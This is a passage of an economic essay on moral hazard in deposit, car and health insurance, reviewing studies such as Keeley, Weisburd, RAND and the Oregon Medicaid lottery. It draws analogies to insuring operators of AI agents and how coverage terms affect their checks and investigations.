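Michael Keeley's 1990 explanation was that banks had lost franchise value, which is the worth today of the profits a bank expects to earn by staying in business. Laws that stopped banks from opening branches in each other's territory had kept competition low and franchise value high. An owner who expected decades of comfortable profit would not gamble with it. In the example above, risky loans gain the owners $8 million on average but bring a one-in-two chance of failure. A franchise worth more than $16 million would make those loans a bad bet for the owners,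 even if depositors never checked on the bank.

Competition then reduced the value of bank charters. Keeley compared the market value of large banking companies' assets with their book value. The average ratio fell sharply in the 1970s and had recovered only partly by the mid-1980s (Furlong and Kwan, 2006, *Sources of Bank Charter Value*). Keeley argued that this fall led banks to take more risk.

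*Banks with Something to Lose* (Demsetz, Saidenberg and Strahan, 1996) extended the test to more than 100 American bank holding companies between 1986 and 1994. Those with more franchise value had steadier share prices, held more capital and spread their loans more widely. They were about as willing as other banks to make risky kinds of loan, so their safety came from diversification and capital. One weakness of this measure of franchise value is that a high share price may partly reflect the value of the government's guarantee, in which case it is a sign of risk.

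Savings and loan associations, or thrifts, took deposits mainly to fund mortgages, and they lost both protections at once. Rising interest rates around 1980 cut the value of their old mortgages and so their capital, while competition reduced their franchise value. Demsetz and colleagues describe how many thrifts then used fully insured deposits to buy junk bonds and commercial property. Many thrifts failed, and taxpayers rescued their insurance fund.

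Most operators of AI agents also have a valuable business to lose, which should restrain them in the same way. The restraint is weakest for a young company with little capital and no steady profit.

### When the guarantee does little harm

Other studies have found no increase in risk, or even a decrease. According to Ioannidou and Penas, Karels and McClatchey (1999) found that American credit unions took less risk after they gained deposit insurance in the 1970s, with a smaller share of loans in arrears. Credit unions belong to the people who save with them, so they have no separate shareholders who would profit from risky lending. This probably explains much of the difference.

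Explicit insurance can also reduce risk-taking when it replaces a vaguer and larger promise. Gropp and Vesala (2004), also cited by Ioannidou and Penas, found that European banks took less risk after governments introduced formal schemes. Before then, investors in some countries could reasonably expect the government to rescue everyone. A formal scheme that covered only small depositors made it more believable that large lenders would lose money if the bank failed, which gave them a reason to watch it. Whether a guarantee weakens care therefore depends on what protection people expected without it.

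Deposit insurance exists to stop runs, in which depositors rush to withdraw because they fear that others will. A run can destroy a sound bank, since no bank keeps enough cash to repay everyone at once. Anginer, Demirguc-Kunt and Zhu (2013), in *How Does Deposit Insurance Affect Bank Risk?*, weighed the benefit of stopping runs against the extra risk from insurance in the years around the 2008 financial crisis. Before the crisis, banks in countries with more generous cover took more risk. During the crisis, banks in countries with deposit insurance were safer. Over the whole period, the harm was larger than the benefit, but good supervision reduced the harm.

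Three safeguards partly replace the monitoring that depositors used to do. The first is supervisors, who examine the bank's loans and can order it to stop making bad ones. Supervision was weak in several of the insured American states, and across countries the results of deposit insurance are worst where institutions are weak.

Capital requirements make a bank's owners pay for more of its losses. If the bank in the example had $20 million of capital and $80 million of deposits, its risky loans would leave the owners with $40 million or nothing, an average of $20 million. Safe loans would also leave them with $20 million, so they would gain nothing on average by choosing the risky loans, and the insurer would lose nothing. The riskiest loans, worth $140 million or $60 million, would still leave the owners better off on average, so a capital requirement only works if it rises with the risk.

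A risk-based premium charges the bank for the risk it creates. If the insurer knew about the risky loans and charged $8 million to cover them, the owners would be no better off than with safe loans. Ioannidou and Penas cite a study by Hovakimian, Kane and Laeven that found that risk-sensitive premiums, coverage limits and coinsurance all reduced the risk that banks shifted to the insurer.

A premium that reflects risk is hard to charge in practice. The FDIC introduced risk-based rates in 1993, but they had little effect for years. *Should Bank Liability Structure Influence Deposit Insurance Pricing?* (2002) reports that most banks paid nothing when the insurance fund held more than 1.25% of insured deposits. Premiums tend to fall to zero in good times, when banks take the risks that later cause failures. Insurers of AI agents face a similar temptation to charge too little in a young market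 with few claims, where a low premium may mostly reflect that no disaster has happened yet.

### The 2023 rescues and the coverage limit

Silicon Valley Bank served technology start-ups, and more than 90% of its deposits were above the $250,000 insurance limit, so its depositors had good reason to watch it. The bank had put much of their money into long-term bonds, which lost value as interest rates rose in 2022. It disclosed the losses in its published accounts, but few customers reacted for months. On 9 March 2023 they tried to withdraw $42 billion in a single day, and regulators closed the bank the next morning.

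Signature Bank in New York failed two days later. The government then said it would protect every depositor at both banks, using a legal exception for failures that threaten the whole financial system. Shareholders were not protected. The FDIC later estimated that covering the uninsured deposits cost about $16 billion, and it charged that amount to other banks, mostly large ones.

These events are evidence against both deposit insurance and relying on depositors to watch banks. Large customers now have some reason to expect a rescue whatever the official limit is, so they have less reason to watch their banks, and neither they nor their banks paid a premium for that protection in advance. But these customers watched poorly even when they had millions at stake. A start-up with its payroll in a bank has neither the skill nor the time to study the bank's bond holdings. It can withdraw its money,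 but when all customers do that at once, the bank has no chance to correct its mistakes.

In May 2023 the FDIC compared three options for deposit insurance: keeping a limit, insuring all deposits, and raising the limit only for accounts that businesses use for payments. It favoured the third. In 2025 Senators Bill Hagerty and Angela Alsobrooks proposed a $10 million limit for accounts that pay no interest, excluding the largest banks. This would avoid one danger seen in the American states, where insured banks could probably draw deposits from safer rivals by offering higher interest. A risky bank could not do that with these accounts, although it could still attract customers with cheap loans or free services.

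The Minneapolis Fed's *A Case for Reforming Federal Deposit Insurance*, written in 1989 during the thrift crisis, made the opposite proposal, that depositors should bear some risk of loss and bank owners should bear more than they did. It accepted that this would make runs more likely. The bank runs of 2023 suggest that this risk is larger than it looked then, because customers can now move their money by phone within hours. The case for higher insurance limits is therefore strongest for payroll and payment accounts, whose owners would not examine the bank anyway, and weakest for large investors who can.

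### Who does the checking afterwards

Deposit insurance removes depositors' reason to check their bank, and the bank may become less careful even though the insurance covers the depositors rather than the bank. The same can happen in any market where customers check a supplier because they would bear the losses from its mistakes. For example, people may review an AI agent's work less if the agent comes with a guarantee against errors.

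When depositors stop monitoring a bank, others sometimes take over. Danisewicz, McGowan and colleagues studied American laws that put depositors ahead of other lenders when a failed bank's assets are shared out. Depositors, now safer, accepted lower interest, while other lenders, now more exposed, demanded higher interest, which suggests that they had more reason to monitor the bank. Similarly, an insurer that takes on customers' losses from AI agents could monitor the operator in their place, if it can see enough of the operator's checks to inspect them.

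## Car insurance: measuring care on the road

For most of the history of car insurance, nobody could see how carefully customers drove. Insurers saw only customers' claims, so economists had to infer care from claims.

Comparing the accident rates of people with more and less cover can't show on its own whether insurance makes drivers careless, because adverse selection would also lead people with more cover to have more accidents. Reporting distorts the comparison too, because a driver whose policy covers only harm to others has no reason to tell the insurer about a scrape on their own car. People with more cover therefore file more claims even when they have the same number of accidents. Cautious people may also buy more cover and drive more safely, which would hide any carelessness that the cover caused.

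### Drivers who chose their own cover

Chiappori and Salanié (2000) ran the best-known version of this test on French drivers with less than three years' experience, whose records were so short that past accidents had little chance to affect their premiums or their driving. They used what the insurer knew about each driver to predict who would buy extra cover and who would have an accident. If drivers with more cover were more careless, or riskier in ways the insurer couldn't see, then those who bought more cover than predicted should also have had more accidents than predicted. Chiappori and Salanié found no such link.

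Puelz and Snow (1994) had earlier found signs of adverse selection in car insurance, but later economists attributed this to the study's equations, which used only about 20 variables and straight-line relationships. Insurers' pricing formulas are more complicated. If a researcher leaves out a risk that the insurer already prices, that risk looks like something only the driver knows.

Moral hazard and adverse selection would both lead to more accidents among well-covered drivers, so finding no link suggests that both were small among these beginners. Moral hazard could still have been present if cautious drivers bought more cover, which would offset its effect. The result may also not hold for other kinds of cover. Spindler, Winter and Hagmayer (2012) applied several such tests to German policies and found that the extent of the problem depended on the level of cover and the risk covered.

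### Cover that came with the job

Ideally, a researcher would assign insurance by lottery. *Identifying Moral Hazard in Car Insurance Contracts* (Weisburd, 2012) uses a rough substitute for a lottery at a large Israeli company. Employees under a collective agreement got free car insurance with the job, while those on individual contracts bought their own. Both groups drove their own cars and commuted to the same workplace.

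Weisburd followed 1,045 employees from 2001 to 2008, some insured through their company and others privately. After an accident, those with company insurance paid only a deductible of about $120. Those with private insurance paid about $160, and their premium rose the next year by 10% after one accident and 30% after a second. The study counted only collisions involving at least two cars, which drivers in both groups were likely to report. Counting every reported accident made the estimated effect of company insurance more than 50% larger, so differences in reporting can distort such comparisons considerably.

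In the 2015 published version of Weisburd's study, company cover saved drivers an average of $235 per accident. Each $100 of that saving raised the chance of an accident in a year by 1.7 percentage points, or about a tenth of the average rate of 16.3%. The 2012 draft estimated a larger effect, 3.4 points per $100, but a smaller saving, about $115. The two versions differ on how much drivers saved, but both imply that company cover added about four accidents a year per hundred drivers.

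The main objection is that people in different jobs may drive differently. Weisburd checked this by looking at new customers' first year with the insurer. Drivers with company cover had an accident rate of 9% in that year and 19% later, while the rate for privately insured drivers stayed at about 15%. If occupation explained the difference, drivers with company cover should have been worse from the start. Weisburd suggests that they needed a year to realise how little an accident would cost them. The 9% may have been partly luck, so the jump may exaggerate the change in their driving.

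Weisburd also cites Schneider (2010), who compared New York taxi drivers who leased their cabs with those who owned them, and attributed a 16% higher accident rate among those who leased to moral hazard. Drivers choose whether to lease, so that estimate depends on how well Schneider controlled for other differences between the two groups.

### Compulsory insurance and road deaths

From 1970 onwards, most American states passed laws requiring drivers to carry insurance. Cohen and Dehejia (2003), in *The Effect of Automobile Insurance and Accident Liability Laws on Traffic Fatalities*, used these laws to study road deaths between 1970 and 1998. Such a law makes some people buy insurance for reasons unrelated to how well they drive, so if deaths rise after it takes effect, the new cover is a likely cause.

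The laws cut the share of uninsured drivers, which averaged 12.9%, by 2.4 percentage points. Cohen and Dehejia estimate that each one-point drop in that share led to about 2% more traffic deaths. There are two reasons to doubt this estimate, which would make insurance a serious danger.

The method essentially divides the laws' effect on deaths by their effect on the share of uninsured drivers. Cohen and Dehejia's direct estimate of the effect on deaths was slightly negative over the whole period and positive in the years close to each law, and neither result was statistically distinguishable from zero. They suggest this is because people who stayed uninsured were now breaking the law and had reason to drive more carefully. Even so, the 2% figure depends on an effect that is hard to detect directly.

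The size of the effect is also hard to believe. If a hundred drivers each cause 1% of road deaths, and total deaths rise by 2% when one of them buys insurance, that driver must now cause three times as many deaths as before. The required increase is smaller if uninsured drivers were already much more dangerous than average, as Cohen and Dehejia think likely, but even a driver who had caused three times the average number of deaths would need to become two-thirds more dangerous.

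Cohen and Dehejia also studied no-fault laws, which 16 states had adopted by 1975. Normally, a driver who negligently causes a crash owes damages to the victims. Under no-fault rules, drivers claim from their own insurers regardless of who caused the crash, and victims can sue only if their injuries pass a threshold. Earlier researchers had disagreed about whether these laws raised or lowered traffic deaths. States usually introduced no-fault and compulsory insurance together, so Cohen and Dehejia compared no-fault states with states that had only compulsory insurance. They found about 6% more deaths under no-fault. The effect was smaller and not statistically significant when they looked only at the years around each change, partly because that left much less data.

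*On the Road Again*, a study of the minimum cover that states require, also found that increases in those minimums between 1982 and 2006 were associated with higher traffic death rates, other things being equal.

### How one accident raises the price of the next

Researchers can also separate moral hazard from selection by following the same drivers as their incentives change. Many insurers raise a driver's premium after a claim. In France, a formula called bonus-malus sets the change. According to Weisburd, in 2003 each year without an accident multiplied the premium by 0.95, and an accident multiplied it by 1.25.

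A driver who pays €1,000 this year will pay €950 next year without an accident and €1,250 with one, so an accident costs €300 in the first year alone. Once the premium is €1,250, the following year's will be about €1,188 without another accident and €1,563 with one, a difference of €375. Each accident makes the next one a quarter more expensive, so drivers who respond to financial incentives should become more careful after each claim.

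Abbring, Chiappori and Pinquet (2003), in *Moral Hazard and Dynamic Insurance Data*, looked for this pattern in the timing of claims. A simple count of claims would not show it, because the drivers with the most past claims tend to be the worst drivers and so have the most future claims too. Among drivers who each had exactly two claims in a year, if claims came at random, the average wait before the first claim would equal the average wait between the two, for good and bad drivers alike. If the first claim made drivers more careful, the second wait would be longer.

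Abbring and colleagues found no evidence of moral hazard in French data. But few drivers have repeat claims, so a test that relies on them would clearly show only a strong effect. In Weisburd's Israeli sample, for example, only 1.9% of yearly policies had more than one accident.

Later researchers did find moral hazard. Weisburd reports that Abbring and co-authors (2008) found it by comparing Dutch drivers who had the same number of accidents in a year but faced different costs for the next one, and that Dionne and co-authors (2012) found it by following French drivers over several years. In Portugal, Jeziorski and co-authors found that a similar pricing system encouraged safer driving but did little to sort risky drivers from safe ones.

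*Experience Rating and Moral Hazard in Insurance Markets* (Li and Zheng, 2024) cites the Portuguese result and uses a much larger sample of its own, more than 7 million policies from China. In 2015, China's insurance regulator began to raise the penalty for claims, one group of regions at a time. Before the reform, a driver with one claim in the previous year paid 10% more for voluntary cover than a driver with none. Afterwards, that driver paid 15% more. Li and Zheng compared regions that had made the change with regions that had not yet made it.

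Claims for damage to other people fell by about 28%, or 2 a month per 1,000 policies. Claims for damage to the driver's own car fell by 52%, or 15 a month per 1,000 policies, and the average claim grew by about 690 yuan because many small ones disappeared. Part of the fall in own-car claims was a change in reporting, since drivers can pay for a small dent themselves to avoid the penalty. Li and Zheng estimate that this change accounts for 46% of the fall and safer driving for the rest, but the split depends on their assumption about how driving responds to penalties of different sizes.

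They treat the 28% fall in claims for damage to others as a measure of safer driving, because drivers have less choice about reporting those accidents. The fall is large, given that the penalty for a first claim rose by only five percentage points. But two drivers can settle a small bump in cash, so some of this fall may also come from unreported accidents. Dionne and Liu (2021) had already found fewer claims after a pilot version of the reform in one Chinese city. However, insurers there began sharing claim records at the same time, which stopped drivers from escaping a penalty by changing insurer.

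Unreported losses would also be a problem with AI agents. An operator whose premium rises after a claim could prevent more errors or stop reporting the small ones, and the insurer would see fewer claims either way.

### Drivers who let the insurer watch

Jin and Vasserman (2021), in *Buying Data from Consumers*, studied an American insurer that offered new customers a discount if they plugged a tracking device into their cars. For up to six months, the device recorded mileage, night driving, speed and harsh braking. The insurer then used the record to set a lasting discount or surcharge. Their data covered more than a million drivers in 22 states between 2012 and 2016, and roughly 10% to 20% of them completed the monitoring.

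While the device was in the car, monitored drivers averaged 0.014 fewer claims per six months than similar unmonitored drivers. This gap arose both because monitored drivers drove more safely and because safer drivers chose to sign up. To separate the two effects, Jin and Vasserman looked at claims after the device was removed. Claims among the monitored drivers rose by 0.009 relative to the unmonitored group, so about 64% of the original gap came from a temporary change in driving and the rest from drivers who were safer all along. After adjusting for drivers who had the device for less than the full period, Jin and Vasserman estimate that monitoring cut a driver's claims by about 30%.

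This comparison assumes that, without monitoring, the two groups' claims would have followed the same trend. Jin and Vasserman could not check this for the period before the drivers joined, but they found no difference in trend in later periods, when nobody was being monitored. The monitored drivers had chosen to sign up, so they may be better than others at changing how they drive, and compulsory monitoring might have less effect. Some of the improvement may also come from people driving less, since the device gave drivers lower scores for high mileage and for driving at night.

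The money at stake was modest. Excluding the discount for signing up, monitored drivers' premiums were about 7% lower on average than those of other drivers at the first renewal. A 30% fall in claims looks large by comparison, and the discount may not be the only cause. The device could beep when it recorded bad driving, and the insurer sent reminders by text message. Jin and Vasserman say they cannot separate the effect of the discount from the effect of knowing that someone is watching.

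### What drivers do with their phones

Jin (2023) later measured behaviour directly in *Re-examining Moral Hazard under Inattention*, using phone sensors to detect when drivers at a ride-hailing company held their phones while driving. Holding a phone for another 2.3 metres in each mile raised the accident rate by about 1%.

These drivers barely reduced their phone use in the rain, even though rain made it much more dangerous. Their phone use also did not change detectably when some states cut the insurance that covered the drivers' own medical costs and the losses other drivers failed to pay. If they had been weighing risks and benefits, they should have used their phones less in both cases, because a crash had become more likely or more expensive. The company then sent one text message to a random group of heavy phone users, warning them about the habit and about possible suspension if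 passengers complained. Their phone use fell by a third on the first day and was still 15% lower after a month.

Jin concludes that drivers mostly don't think about the risk, so insurance has little care to weaken. If so, much of the effect that other researchers found in claims data may reflect what drivers report rather than how they drive. But the test of insurance was weak, because the state cuts changed only a small part of what a crash would cost drivers. They kept almost unlimited cover for harm to others and already faced a high deductible for damage to their own cars. The warning also carried a threat of suspension, but Jin points out that phone use fell even on trips to pick up passengers, when nobody was in the car to complain, which suggests that the reminder itself caused much of the drop.

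### Fear of injury

If fear of being hurt keeps drivers careful, insurance should have the most effect on accidents that cost only money. Weisburd tested this by separating collisions in parking areas from collisions on the road. In the 2012 draft, when accidents cost drivers less, there was a statistically significant rise in parking collisions but not in road collisions. This is consistent with fear of injury keeping drivers careful, but doesn't prove it. The road estimate was imprecise, ranging from 1.7 percentage points per $100 to almost nothing depending on how Weisburd calculated it.

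Cohen and Dehejia's result contradicts the expectation that deaths would respond least to insurance because drivers fear for their lives. Two things could explain it: the victims are often other people, such as pedestrians, and the drivers who bought insurance only when the law forced them to may have been unusually reckless. But the laws' direct effect on deaths was so weak that the estimate is more likely too high. The evidence is better for ordinary accidents, where estimates range from no effect to a change of roughly 30%, and the larger figures come from penalties and monitoring, not from cover itself.

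For the operator of an AI agent, most errors are like parking scrapes, since they cost money but injure nobody at the company. Insurance may also reduce care more in a company than on the road, because a driver picks up a phone without thinking about the deductible, while a manager deciding whether to keep paying $3,000 a year for refund review sees that cost in a budget.

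## Health insurance: what cost-sharing does and does not improve

Car insurers pay for crashes that a more careful driver might have avoided, while health insurers pay for treatment, and patients have a good deal of say over how much they get. Most research on health insurance therefore measures ex post moral hazard, which here means the extra spending that insurance causes once someone is ill. Much less of it examines whether insured people take less care of their health beforehand.

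Operators of AI agents face both kinds of choice, and the health evidence is a better guide to the spending that follows a loss. It also shows how people choose when they must pay for something whose value they can't easily judge. A manager faces that problem when deciding whether to spend $5,000 investigating an odd entry in an AI agent's logs.

Cost-sharing, the part of a medical bill that the patient pays, discourages people from getting care. A deductible on damages gives operators a reason to prevent harm, because they have to pay part of any award. But a deductible on the cost of investigations would discourage operators from investigating, much like cost-sharing in health care.

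### Six plans, assigned at random

Between 1974 and 1981, RAND, an American research institute, gave health insurance to more than 5,800 people in about 2,000 families at six sites. RAND randomly assigned each family to a plan, so any initial differences between the people in each plan could not have come from riskier people choosing more cover.

Four of the plans charged families 0%, 25%, 50% or 95% of their medical bills. A fifth charged 25% for most services and 50% for dental and outpatient mental health care. A sixth charged 95% for outpatient care and nothing for hospital care. Most plans with charges capped a family's yearly payments at 5%, 10% or 15% of its income or $1,000 (about $4,000 in 2011 dollars), whichever was less. About a third of the people with a cap reached it during the year, and after that their care was free.

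*The RAND Health Insurance Experiment, Three Decades Later* (Aron-Dine, Einav and Finkelstein, 2013) re-analysed the data. The table gives its results for four plans, in 2011 dollars. It leaves out the mixed plan and the small 50% plan, whose families differed from the others at the start.

| Share of the bill the family paid | Average yearly spending per person | People with any spending in a year | People who refused the plan or left early |
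|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $2,170 | 93% | 12% |
| 25% | $1,522 | 85% | 26% |
| 95% outside hospital, nothing inside | $1,697 | 81% | 28% |
| 95% | $1,325 | 76% | 37% |

People in the 95% plan spent 39% less than people with free care. Most of that reduction, $648, came from raising the patient's share of the bill from zero to 25%. Raising it to 95% cut spending by only another $197, a difference that could be due to chance. Patients can skip doctor visits one at a time, unlike the refund desk's all-or-nothing review, so a modest charge can change their behaviour.

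*The Health Insurance Experiment* (Brook, Keeler and colleagues, 2006), RAND's own summary, reports smaller falls, of 20% in the 25% plan and about 30% in the 95% plan. Analysts often reduce the experiment to a price elasticity of −0.2, meaning that a 10% rise in price cuts use by 2%. Aron-Dine and colleagues warn that this figure depends on modelling choices, because the price a patient faced changed during the year as the family approached its cap. When they compared the plans in pairs, most of their estimates fell between −0.1 and −0.5. An insurer therefore couldn't safely apply the figure to a health policy with a different structure, let alone to a policy for AI agents.

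### What patients gave up

RAND's researchers found that people who paid part of the bill cut back on effective treatment about as much as on treatment that rarely helps. They sorted medical conditions according to how well treatment was known to work. Among adults with acute conditions for which treatment is highly effective, 28% of those with free care sought treatment in a given year, against 19% of those who paid a share. For conditions that treatment rarely helps, the figures were 11% and 7%, so use fell by about a third in both cases. Doctors did not become more selective either, as 23% of hospital stays were inappropriate whether or not the patient paid.

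Patients saved mainly by not going to the doctor. Once they went, their share of the bill had only a modest effect on how much treatment they received. This probably explains why the cuts were so indiscriminate, since patients have to decide whether to go before they have a diagnosis.

For the average participant, this drop in care did no measurable harm to health. But the poorest and sickest 6% did better with free care on 4 of the 30 conditions that RAND measured. Poor patients with high blood pressure lowered it more under free care, and the researchers projected that this would cut deaths among people with the condition by about 10%. People who paid a share of the cost worried less about their health and lost fewer days to illness and medical appointments.

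Much of the extra care under the free plan probably achieved little, since going without it would otherwise have harmed more people. But the health estimates were less precise than the spending estimates, and the experiment followed families for only three to five years, so it could have missed slow or uncommon harm.

### The people who left

By John Nyman's count, 179 of 2,664 adults (6.7%) voluntarily left the plans with charges, compared with 5 of 1,294 (0.4%) in the free plan. Nyman, of the University of Minnesota, argued in a 2007 article that these departures distort the results. PNHP, a doctors' group that campaigns for public health insurance, excerpts the article in *Cracks in the moral hazard foundation*.

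Families had signed over their old insurance to RAND, but they got it back if they left the experiment. Nyman's explanation is that some people learned they needed an expensive operation, left, and had it under their old policy, which probably covered it in full. Their hospital stays never appeared in RAND's records, so cost-sharing would seem to cut hospital use without harming anyone's health, even though the patients had been treated elsewhere.

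The RAND investigators replied in *Attrition in the RAND Health Insurance Experiment* (Newhouse, Brook and colleagues, 2008) that a family facing a hospital stay would have lost money by leaving, and that those who left had used about as much care beforehand as those who stayed. They calculated that Nyman's explanation would require every adult in every family that withdrew to go into hospital once a year for the rest of the experiment. They had also traced the health of most of those who left early, and including these people did not change the health results.

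Nyman answered in *Health plan switching and attrition bias in the RAND health insurance experiment* (2008), citing an earlier analysis of the people who dropped out of the plans with charges. These people were predicted to have 34.5% more hospital stays than they actually had, which Nyman took as a sign that some expected a stay and left before it. The difference could also mean that they were healthier than the prediction assumed.

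Aron-Dine and colleagues later calculated the worst-case effect of the departures. They removed the highest-spending 28% of people from the free plan, which left equal shares of people in the free plan and the 95% plan. They also corrected for unfiled claims, since people in the 95% plan had failed to claim for 12% of their spending outside hospital, against 4% in the free plan. On a logarithmic scale, which gives more weight to people who stop spending altogether, the fall in spending shrank from 75% to 49%. The fall in the share of people with any spending also remained, but the falls in hospital use and in average dollars spent, which depends heavily on a few very large bills, did not.

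RAND therefore provides strong evidence that charging patients reduces doctor visits, but weak evidence that it reduces hospital stays. Nyman is probably wrong that people leaving the experiment explain most of the overall result, but his objection weakens the most striking claim, that patients can do without a quarter of hospital stays without harming their health.

Nyman also objected to counting all extra medical care as waste, since people don't have liver transplants just because they are free. Insurance moves money from people who stay well to people who fall ill, some of whom can then buy treatment that they could not otherwise afford and that is worth far more than it costs. Similarly, after an AI agent's mistake, an insured operator might find and help every customer the agent wrongly refused, while an uninsured one would help only those who complained. The insurer would pay more,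 but some of that money would repair real harm.

### Oregon's lottery

In 2008 Oregon held a lottery for a limited number of places in Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people on low incomes, drawing about 30,000 names from a waiting list of almost 90,000. The lottery made it possible to compare cover with no cover, which RAND did not do. About two years later, Baicker, Taubman and colleagues (2013) interviewed and tested 12,229 lottery winners and losers for *The Oregon Experiment*.

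Winning the lottery only gave people the right to apply for Medicaid, and many did not enrol. Winning raised the chance of having Medicaid by about 24 percentage points, so Baicker and colleagues estimated the effect of cover itself as roughly four times the difference in outcomes between winners and losers.

Coverage raised yearly medical spending by $1,172, or about 35%. People made 2.7 more doctor visits than the average of 5.5 among those who lost the lottery. Their use of hospitals and emergency departments did not change detectably. The share who screened positive for depression fell from 30% to about 21%. Medical bills above 30% of a person's income almost disappeared.

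Blood pressure, cholesterol and blood sugar did not improve significantly, but few participants had these conditions, so the results do not prove that the extra care was useless, as some readers concluded. About 16% of those without cover had high blood pressure, and the estimates are consistent with anything from a 7-percentage-point fall in that share to a rise of about 4 points. Cover did lead to more diabetes diagnoses and more use of diabetes drugs. Going by clinical trials, that much extra medication would lower average blood sugar by too little for the study to detect.

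### Did people compare prices?

Supporters of high deductibles expect patients to shop around. A large American firm provided a good test when it moved its staff from a plan with free care to one with a family deductible of $3,000 to $4,000. Above the deductible, families paid 10% of most bills up to a yearly maximum. Both plans covered the same doctors and services. The firm also paid families a yearly sum about equal to what the average family would now pay, so the staff were not much poorer overall.

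In *What Does a Deductible Do?*, Brot-Goldberg, Chandra and colleagues (2017) followed more than 76,000 employees and family members for six years, during which their employer replaced free care with a plan that had a deductible. Spending fell by 11.8% to 13.8%, after adjusting for a rush of treatment in the last three months of free care that would otherwise exaggerate the fall. The employer moved everyone still on free care at once, so the study has no randomly chosen comparison group, but a comparison with people who had switched earlier by choice gave a similar estimate.

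People did not compare prices. Without allowing for the rush, they bought 17.9% fewer services in the first year, and moving to cheaper kinds of treatment saved another 2.2%. But for any given procedure, they went to slightly more expensive providers than before, which added 3.6% to spending. The firm had given them an online tool for comparing prices, but only 22% of survey respondents had ever logged in. Patients who paid more than the median price for their procedure could have cut total spending by about 20% by switching to a median-priced provider. They were no better at finding cheaper providers in the second year.

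As in the RAND experiment, they cut good and bad care alike:

| Care that usually does little good | Change in use | Care that usually does a lot of good | Change in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antibiotics for acute respiratory infections | −44% | Diabetes drugs | −48% |
| Head scans for uncomplicated headaches | −31% | Physical therapy | −30% |
| Sinus scans for acute sinusitis | −26% | Drugs for high blood pressure | −24% |
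| Back scans for non-specific back pain | −21% | Cholesterol-lowering statins | −20% |

General preventive care fell by 7.5% even though it was still free. People were visiting their doctor less often, and they missed the check-ups they would have had at the visits they skipped.

They also misread the deductible. Suppose a patient expects $20,000 of treatment in a year and has a $3,500 deductible. She will pay the $3,500 whatever she does, so skipping a $200 visit in February saves her only about $20 by the end of the year. People still cut their spending by 42% while they were under the deductible, compared with similar people in earlier years, after allowing for what they could expect to pay by the end of the year. The sickest quarter, who were almost certain to pass the deductible, also cut back. A company's finance department should do this calculation better, but these employees were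 well paid, mostly college graduates and comfortable with technology, and they did not learn to look ahead in the second year.

### Smoking, weight and check-ups

Health insurance provides much less evidence about care before a loss. RAND tested whether people take better care of themselves when they pay more of their own medical costs, and found no difference, including in smoking and obesity. The test was weak because every family had some insurance and a cap on its payments, so even those with the highest charges stood to save little money by staying healthy.

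In Oregon the difference in cover was much larger. Smoking rose by an estimated 5.6 percentage points, from 43%, but the plausible range ran from a fall of 2.5 points to a rise of 13.7, so there may have been no change. The estimated change in obesity was close to zero, with a similarly wide range. These results don't cover drinking, and weight is only a rough guide to exercise. The two experiments show no sign that insurance makes people live less healthily, but they don't rule out an effect large enough to matter to an insurer.

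Smoking is also a poor proxy for how careful an operator is, because lung cancer is a much stronger reason to quit than a hospital bill, and no insurance policy can make up for having cancer.

Insurance increased use of the preventive care it paid for. With Medicaid, the share of people who had their cholesterol checked in a year rose from 27% to about 42%, and the share of women over 50 who had a mammogram roughly doubled from 29%. An insurer that paid for testing AI agents might likewise increase testing, even if covering losses gave operators less reason of their own to test.

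### When a charge makes choices worse

In the standard economic argument, any care that people drop when they face a charge was worth less to them than it cost. If someone skips a $100 treatment because of a $20 charge, the treatment must have been worth less than $20 to them, so skipping it saves at least $80. Economists can then calculate the waste from how much people cut back, without looking at their health. One such calculation from the RAND results put the loss from free care at $291 per person in 1984 dollars, compared with a plan in which patients paid 95% of the bill.

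Katherine Baicker, first author of the Oregon study, disputes this with two other economists in *Behavioral Hazard in Health Insurance* (Baicker, Mullainathan and Schwartzstein, 2012). They argue that patients also make mistakes. Patients forget their pills, have no symptoms to prompt them, put too much weight on a small cost today or misjudge what a treatment does. The economists call it behavioral hazard when a patient is wrong about a treatment or fails to act on what they know. Under moral hazard, by contrast, the patient correctly sees that a treatment is worth little but takes it because someone else pays.

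If the $100 treatment in the example is a drug that would do the patient $1,000 of good, skipping it is a net loss of $900, and the charge has made the patient's choice worse. Researchers can't tell whether this has happened from how much people cut back, so they have to measure health as well. The economists did this for a trial that gave free drugs to people who had recently had a heart attack, instead of charging them roughly $10 to $25. Free drugs raised the share of prescribed medication that patients took by about 5 percentage points, from a starting level of between 35% and 50%, and patients had fewer major heart and artery problems afterwards. By the standard method, abolishing the charge caused a slight economic loss, but when the economists counted the health benefit, they found a gain ten times as large.

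Defenders of the standard view can reply that patients know things researchers do not, such as side effects. The economists accept this in some cases but doubt that it explains why someone would refuse a cheap pill that has few side effects and substantially cuts their risk of death. They also cite a finding that a $10 rise in charges cut the use of cholesterol drugs about as much among high-risk patients as among low-risk ones, although informed high-risk patients should have been more reluctant to stop. Reminders also get people to take more of their medicine, which would make no sense if they had already weighed its benefits and drawbacks. The ride-hailing drivers who put down their phones after one text message are a similar case.

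Mistakes can also lead patients to use too much medical care. The published version, Baicker, Mullainathan and Schwartzstein (2015), notes that people buy some useless treatments even at full price. *Value Based Cost Sharing Meets the Theory of Moral Hazard* (Pauly and Blavin, 2007) concludes that charges should be lower for treatments patients underrate and higher for those they overrate. How strongly patients respond to price still matters in both cases. Mark Pauly also wrote the 1968 comment that made the case against full cover.

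Operators can misjudge the value of their checks in the same way. If the refund desk's manager believes that the $3,000 review cuts the yearly chance of a $100,000 loss by two percentage points instead of six, the review looks worth only $2,000, and the company will skip it even when it is uninsured and bears the whole loss. A larger deductible can't correct that belief. An insurer that covered the whole loss and knew the true figure would save money on average by paying for the review itself. A model that overestimates the accuracy of its answers could likewise answer when it should abstain.

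Making operators pay part of the cost is hardest to justify for investigations of early warnings. An operator that has to pay the first $10,000 of any investigation will probably ignore more odd log entries, and like the patients in these studies, it will have to decide which to investigate before it knows which are serious.

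## Deductibles, coinsurance and limits: how much loss to leave with the insured

The case for leaving operators with part of a loss is stronger for damages and money paid out in error than for investigations. A policy can leave part of a loss with the operator through a deductible, coinsurance or a limit. These terms can give an operator the same incentive to prevent a loss while exposing it to different amounts of risk. The best choice depends on whether the operator's care changes how often losses happen or how large they are.

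### The smallest share that keeps the review

At the refund desk, the $3,000 review cuts the chance of a $100,000 loss by six percentage points, so it is worth its price to the operator only if the operator bears at least $50,000 of the loss. A $50,000 deductible leaves the operator with that share, and so does 50% coinsurance. The two are equivalent as long as every loss is exactly $100,000.

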